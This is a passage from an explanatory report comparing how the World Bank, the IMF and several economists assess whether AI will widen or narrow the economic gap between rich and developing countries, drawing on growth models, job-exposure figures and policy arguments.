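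With small AI, however, a farmer who gets advice by phone may never need the network of agricultural advisers that richer countries built. This resembles the one case of leapfrogging that Gill accepted in 2020, the mobile phone. He still did not claim that a country could build a modern economy without electricity or schooling.

The timetable is the harder problem. The foreword gives no calculation to support the decade or the century. In the press release, the World Bank made the promise conditional on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, and warned that AI could otherwise widen the divide between countries. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, an article for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, put that condition in the headline. But those gaps take a long time to close, as the bank's own staff say. A narrow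 tool that runs on phones people already own could spread within ten years, but gains across a whole economy will probably take longer.

The bank's staff also used Gill's 2020 figures for earlier technologies to show how fast AI is spreading. Gill's figures measured the time before technologies were widely used, but the staff presented them as the time taken to reach lower-income countries. By contrast, ChatGPT drew half of its traffic from middle-income countries within six months. That shows how quickly AI arrives, but in the twentieth century, how intensively countries used technologies did more to separate rich and poor than how soon the technologies arrived.

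Others still made the hopeful argument after Gill left the World Bank. China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026) reports that experts at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October described AI as a tool for creating jobs and said it could speed up progress in developing economies that might otherwise take decades. Gill had spoken of a century, so theirs was the more modest claim.

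## How the IMF and other economists see the gap

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. Its economists have studied AI and the income gap since 2020, the year of Gill's essay, and have mostly expected AI to favour rich countries. The views in their working papers are their own, but Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has voiced similar worries in public.

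### How automation could draw investment out of poor countries

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled one advanced and one developing economy. Both produce goods with workers, ordinary capital and "robots", a word the model uses for AI and other new technologies as well as machines. Robots replace workers, and the AI revolution is simply a rise in robots' productivity. The gap can then widen through wages, investment and export prices:

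- Workers in the rich country earn more, so firms there have more reason to replace them and use more robots from the start. Suppose robots contribute 20% of output in the rich country and 5% in the poor one. If robots become 10% more productive, output rises by about 2% in the rich country and 0.5% in the poor one, before anyone invests more.
- Better robots raise the return on investment most where firms already use many of them. Capital therefore moves to the rich country, and output in the developing country falls for a time.
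- If robots replace unskilled workers but help skilled ones, goods that take a lot of unskilled labour become cheaper. Poor countries tend to export those goods, so their output can fall permanently.

This matches Gill's June warning, but for a different reason. Gill worried about what poor countries lack, whereas in the model a poor country with good electricity, internet and skills could still fall behind, because low wages give its firms less reason to automate.

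The model conflicts more sharply with Gill's August foreword, where he counted it as an advantage that AI threatens fewer jobs in developing economies. In the model, that is why they gain less. The difference comes from whether AI is assumed to replace workers or help them. The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* cites, as evidence for replacement, that higher wages go with heavier use of robots. That evidence predates ChatGPT, and generative AI has so far been more useful in offices than in unskilled manual work, so the fall in poor countries' export prices now looks less likely. But the pull on investment does not depend on which workers AI replaces.

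A newer IMF model of Asia, in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), also includes the rising cost of capital. In the model, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster at once. Developing economies adopt it later, and at first the higher cost of capital slows their growth. The divergence is temporary but could last a long time. Gill's case for moving quickly leaves out this cost. The AI boom elsewhere may make it more expensive for a government to borrow for power lines.

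### Exposed jobs by income group

The IMF's best-known figures on AI, from 2024, estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to it, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. VentureBeat reported that the worldwide figure was 40%.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global Impact of AI* that the IMF's method uses a 2021 index comparing what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires. A job counts as highly exposed if its occupation scores above the median, so about half of all occupations are highly exposed, however capable AI is. The figures are useful for comparing countries but are little help in judging how much work AI can do. The median cutoff also helps explain why the IMF's 60% for rich countries is so much higher than the 33% implied by the World Bank's job figures. Gill and the IMF agree that exposure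 rises with income, as both sets of figures show.

In October 2026, Georgieva was still using a worldwide figure of about 40% and called AI's effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami", according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The 2021 index predates ChatGPT and the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because the threshold is relative, those agents would change the IMF's figures only if they changed the ranking of occupations.

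### The IMF's growth estimates

Cerutti and colleagues turned exposure into estimates of growth. They began with a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scaled it for everyone else:

> Country's gain = benchmark gain × (country's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index that averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries about 0.35. In services and construction, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives low-income countries about a third of the American productivity gain in that sector. Access means the availability of chips, data and other AI technology, and the main scenarios assume that every country has all it needs.

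The researchers then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which firms invest, countries trade and exchange rates adjust. They assumed that AI would raise American productivity by 1.5% over ten years in a low case and 4.3% in a high case. Acemoglu estimates 0.7%, and the median estimate of the economists Aghion and Bunel is 6.8%.

| Rise in output after ten years | Low case | High case |
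| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe's group | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia and some neighbours | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

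The low-income group contains only eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria, which the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income. Most of the world's poorest countries are in the last row.

All the figures are relative to a world without AI. In the high case, a low-income country that would otherwise have had 10% of American income after ten years would have about 9.7%. Its growth relative to the United States would be a little under 0.3 percentage points a year lower. Developing economies outside China and India had a growth lead of about one point in Gill's forecasts, and a smaller one per person, so many of them would still catch up, but more slowly. When Cerutti and colleagues conclude that AI will worsen inequality between countries, they mean compared with a world without AI, and are not forecasting that the gap will grow. The effect they find is also much smaller than in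 the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, in which developing economies lose 1.6 points of their growth lead.

Two further scenarios, both based on the high case, vary access and preparedness. In the first, export controls or other barriers halve the productivity gains of developing economies other than China. Their output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, leaving the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. In the second, developing economies become as well prepared as the best-prepared country in their own group, which narrows the difference but leaves much of it.

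The second scenario assumes preparedness well below the American level, so it does not show what would happen if poor countries closed the shortfalls that Gill listed in June. As a rough estimate from the formula, low-income countries with a preparedness score of 0.77 would get about 70% of the American productivity gain in services and construction. Their gain would be smaller because fewer of their workers do the kind of work AI affects.

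Gill could object that the formula leaves out his best argument, which was that expert help is worth more where experts are scarce. The formula assumes that, at a given level of preparedness, AI is worth the same in an exposed job anywhere. Farming belongs to the least exposed sector, which scores 0.17 in low-income countries, so the formula would count little benefit from better weather forecasts for farmers. Running the model cannot settle this disagreement because it is about one of the model's assumptions.

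Other omissions could make the estimates too favourable to poor countries. The model leaves out the difficulty of reorganising firms and the slump in productivity that can come before the gains, as it did when factories moved from steam to electricity. It also omits foreign ownership, and therefore the profits that flow to owners abroad.

Cerutti and colleagues were more hopeful about leapfrogging than Gill had been in 2020. They wrote that it "cannot be dismissed", citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model with fewer top-end chips than its rivals, and M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by phone without a bank branch. Neither example weakens Gill's argument much, because China already had engineers and data centres, and M-Pesa relied on the mobile phone, the one case of leapfrogging he accepted.

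### The capacity to use AI

A later IMF paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), focuses on what countries do with a technology once they have it, rather than on access. Imam and Temple found that poorer countries have narrowed the gaps in capital and schooling more readily than the gap in productivity. They also estimated that the expected time for a country to leave the lowest-productivity group is about 65 years if its human capital (roughly, the skills and education of its workers) is below a certain level, and about 25 years if it is above that level.

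This supports Gill's preference for adapting AI to local conditions, and it fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that the use of a technology matters more than its arrival. It fits badly with Gill's hope that AI could do a century's work in a decade. The 65-year figure is based on how countries developed in the past, so it would be too high if AI itself made learning much faster. Imam and Temple allowed for this, and thought AI could speed convergence if it made learning and adaptation cheaper in weaker economies, but could reinforce the gaps if it mainly helped skilled workers and capable firms. Results like those from Rori, the mathematics tutor in Ghana, are evidence about which of these happens.

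### The IMF in the autumn of 2026

The IMF has also made the hopeful case. In February, six months before Gill's foreword, the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) described a woman far from any oncologist who gets a diagnosis from a photograph on her phone, and a farmer who learns which crop to plant. It estimated that AI could raise world growth by up to 0.8 percentage points a year.

In late August, three weeks after Gill called AI a lifeline, Georgieva said the risk of falling behind on AI was "most profound" in developing economies, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). In Singapore on 7 October, she said the AI boom was helping China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others with strong technology industries but bypassing most countries, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to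 curb debt*.

The IMF released its forecasts the following week, at its annual meetings with the World Bank in Bangkok. 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. Energy importers with few links to the AI industry, including many low-income countries, faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) reported that Georgieva, in her speech on 16 October, described a world economy caught between energy shocks and a surge of AI investment, where steady overall growth hid wide differences between countries.

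These statements are mostly about who sells chips and equipment and who builds data centres. Gill's August argument was about who will benefit from using AI, so both could be right. The figure of 32 economies is also a poor measure of the gap between rich and poor. War in the Middle East has helped concentrate growth, and two of the countries gaining most from AI, China and India, are developing economies.

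Georgieva and Gill differ more clearly over jobs. She expected AI's net effect to be positive, but said that many of the new jobs would be in services that "don't pay a lot", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. She also warned that AI was reducing demand for the routine work in which graduates start their careers. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, was closer to Gill. According to China Daily, he thought the greater risk for developing economies might be adopting AI too slowly to create jobs and growth. But he told the meetings that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries would reach working age over the next decade, while projections showed only 420 million new jobs, a shortage that even a modest loss of entry-level office work would worsen.

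### Lost exports and unsuitable technology

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, two American economists, are more worried about trade. Dozens of countries have escaped poverty by exporting natural resources or goods manufactured with cheap labour. INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, their summary of a 2021 working paper, describes three threats to that strategy. AI automates labour, so cheap workers become less of an advantage. It allows firms to produce more with fewer natural resources. And it favours a few dominant companies, because a company with a slightly better AI product can serve the whole world.

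Governments can tax the winners and compensate the losers if both live in the same country. If the winners live abroad, a poor country's government has little to tax. This is a weakness in Gill's 2020 case for efficient taxes and transfers, which help only countries that have gains to share.

Gill partly agrees with Korinek and Stiglitz, since he conceded in August that AI could close off a route to middle-class work through exported services. They differ mainly because Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether poor countries can keep growing through exports, while Gill concentrated on better health care, teaching and farming at home. A country could get those improvements and still lose the export industries that might have made it rich.

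The evidence since 2021 is mixed. The AI boom has so far raised energy demand and pushed up commodity prices, which helps countries that export fuel and is the opposite of their second threat. Cheap open models have also limited the power of any single AI company. The threat to cheap labour has appeared first in some outsourced office work rather than in the factories they had in mind.

In a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate, the Turkish-American economist Daron Acemoglu objected to the kind of AI that companies were building. He called AI an "inappropriate technology", economists' term for technology that suits the country that invented it but not the countries that import it. Companies in rich countries design technology to save labour, which is expensive there. Poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital, so they need technology that makes workers more productive. He compared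 AI to seeds bred for temperate climates, which may do badly in the tropics.

His remedy was a "Green Revolution for AI". In the original Green Revolution, researchers developed high-yielding crops for developing countries, such as IR8, a rice bred in the Philippines from Indonesian and Taiwanese varieties. He similarly wanted developing countries to set their own direction for AI, with international funding, and to use it for education, health care and advice to farmers.

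Gill favoured much the same uses and shared Acemoglu's suspicion that the largest technology companies aim to save on skilled labour. But Acemoglu thought the direction of research had to shift, whereas Gill thought most countries could adapt existing technology. Their disagreement is partly factual, and developments since 2020 have supported Gill's view. General-purpose models have proved useful for tutoring and advice as well as automation, and using them takes far less capital than building them. Acemoglu's point about fit has held up better. The medical AI system in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests is an example of what he feared.

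### Using other countries' models

Nobel laureate Michael Spence is the economist closest to Gill's August position. In *Why Emerging Economies Are Embracing AI* (2025), he argued that talk of an AI divide focuses too much on building models, which happens mainly in the United States and China. Adapting and using those models costs much less.

Spence's most detailed example is credit. A small trader with no collateral or financial records usually can't get a bank loan. Once customers pay by phone, the trader builds up a record of sales, which AI can use to judge whether a loan is safe. Lenders can then make small loans profitably, and the business can grow and hire. He also expected AI assistants to shorten training by passing on what experienced workers know.

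Gill likewise wanted countries to adopt and adapt AI before trying to build it. Spence was more explicit about the conditions: reliable electricity, fast and affordable mobile internet, and rules that let people share their data safely. He thought many emerging economies already met these conditions, a narrower claim than Gill's about developing economies in general. He did not ask whether rich countries would gain even more, so his argument is compatible with the IMF's estimates, in which every group gains but the gap narrows more slowly.

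*A New Industrial Revolution*, an article from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, notes that Kazakhstan is much less exposed to AI than China, although their incomes per person are similar. Gill's comparisons of developing economies with high-income ones don't show differences like this. The article's measure of exposure is crude, however, because it uses what each country exported in 2021 and leaves out services, where much of AI's effect is likely to be.

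The UN Development Programme disputes Gill's claim that poor countries have less to fear. It argues in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) that AI's benefits go to well-prepared countries, while the disruption falls hardest on people least able to cope. Gill counted the jobs at risk, and UNDP also considers how well people could recover from losing one. That is a fair addition, but UNDP's job figures compare women with men and younger workers with older ones, so they don't show that poor countries suffer more than rich ones. Its electricity example is stronger. Countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids could end up hosting data centres for foreign companies, suffering the environmental damage and earning little of the profit.

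### Several shortages at once

Gill, Spence and the IMF all treat shortages of power, internet access and skills as problems that countries can overcome. If AI becomes valuable enough, investors may have a reason to supply what is missing. That is less likely when a country has several shortages at once.

Suppose a farmer needs four things to benefit from AI: electricity, a phone connection, advice in a language she understands and credit to buy better seed. If half of farmers have each of these, and having one makes a farmer no more likely to have another, only about 6% have all four. Bringing electricity to everyone would raise that to 12.5%. The company that built the power lines would see little new demand from AI, because most of its customers would still lack something else. Even after well over a century, electricity's usefulness has not been enough to bring it to everyone.

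The IMF's preparedness index does not capture this, because it takes an average. When a country improves its internet, its score rises by the same amount whether or not its people have the skills to use it. If shortages do block one another, the model overstates the gain from fixing one and may understate the gain from fixing them together. Gill's staff had described the same problem in Thai clinics, but in his call to move quickly, Gill doesn't say how a poor government could afford to tackle everything at once.

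AI agents could relieve one of these shortages by doing work for which a country lacks programmers, accountants or managers, but they could also make it easier for foreign companies to do that work without hiring locally. Alonso, Acemoglu, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT, and Cerutti and Spence wrote before 2026. Imam and Temple's paper is recent, but its figures of 65 and 25 years are based on countries' past performance. None of these estimates measures how agents will affect the gap.
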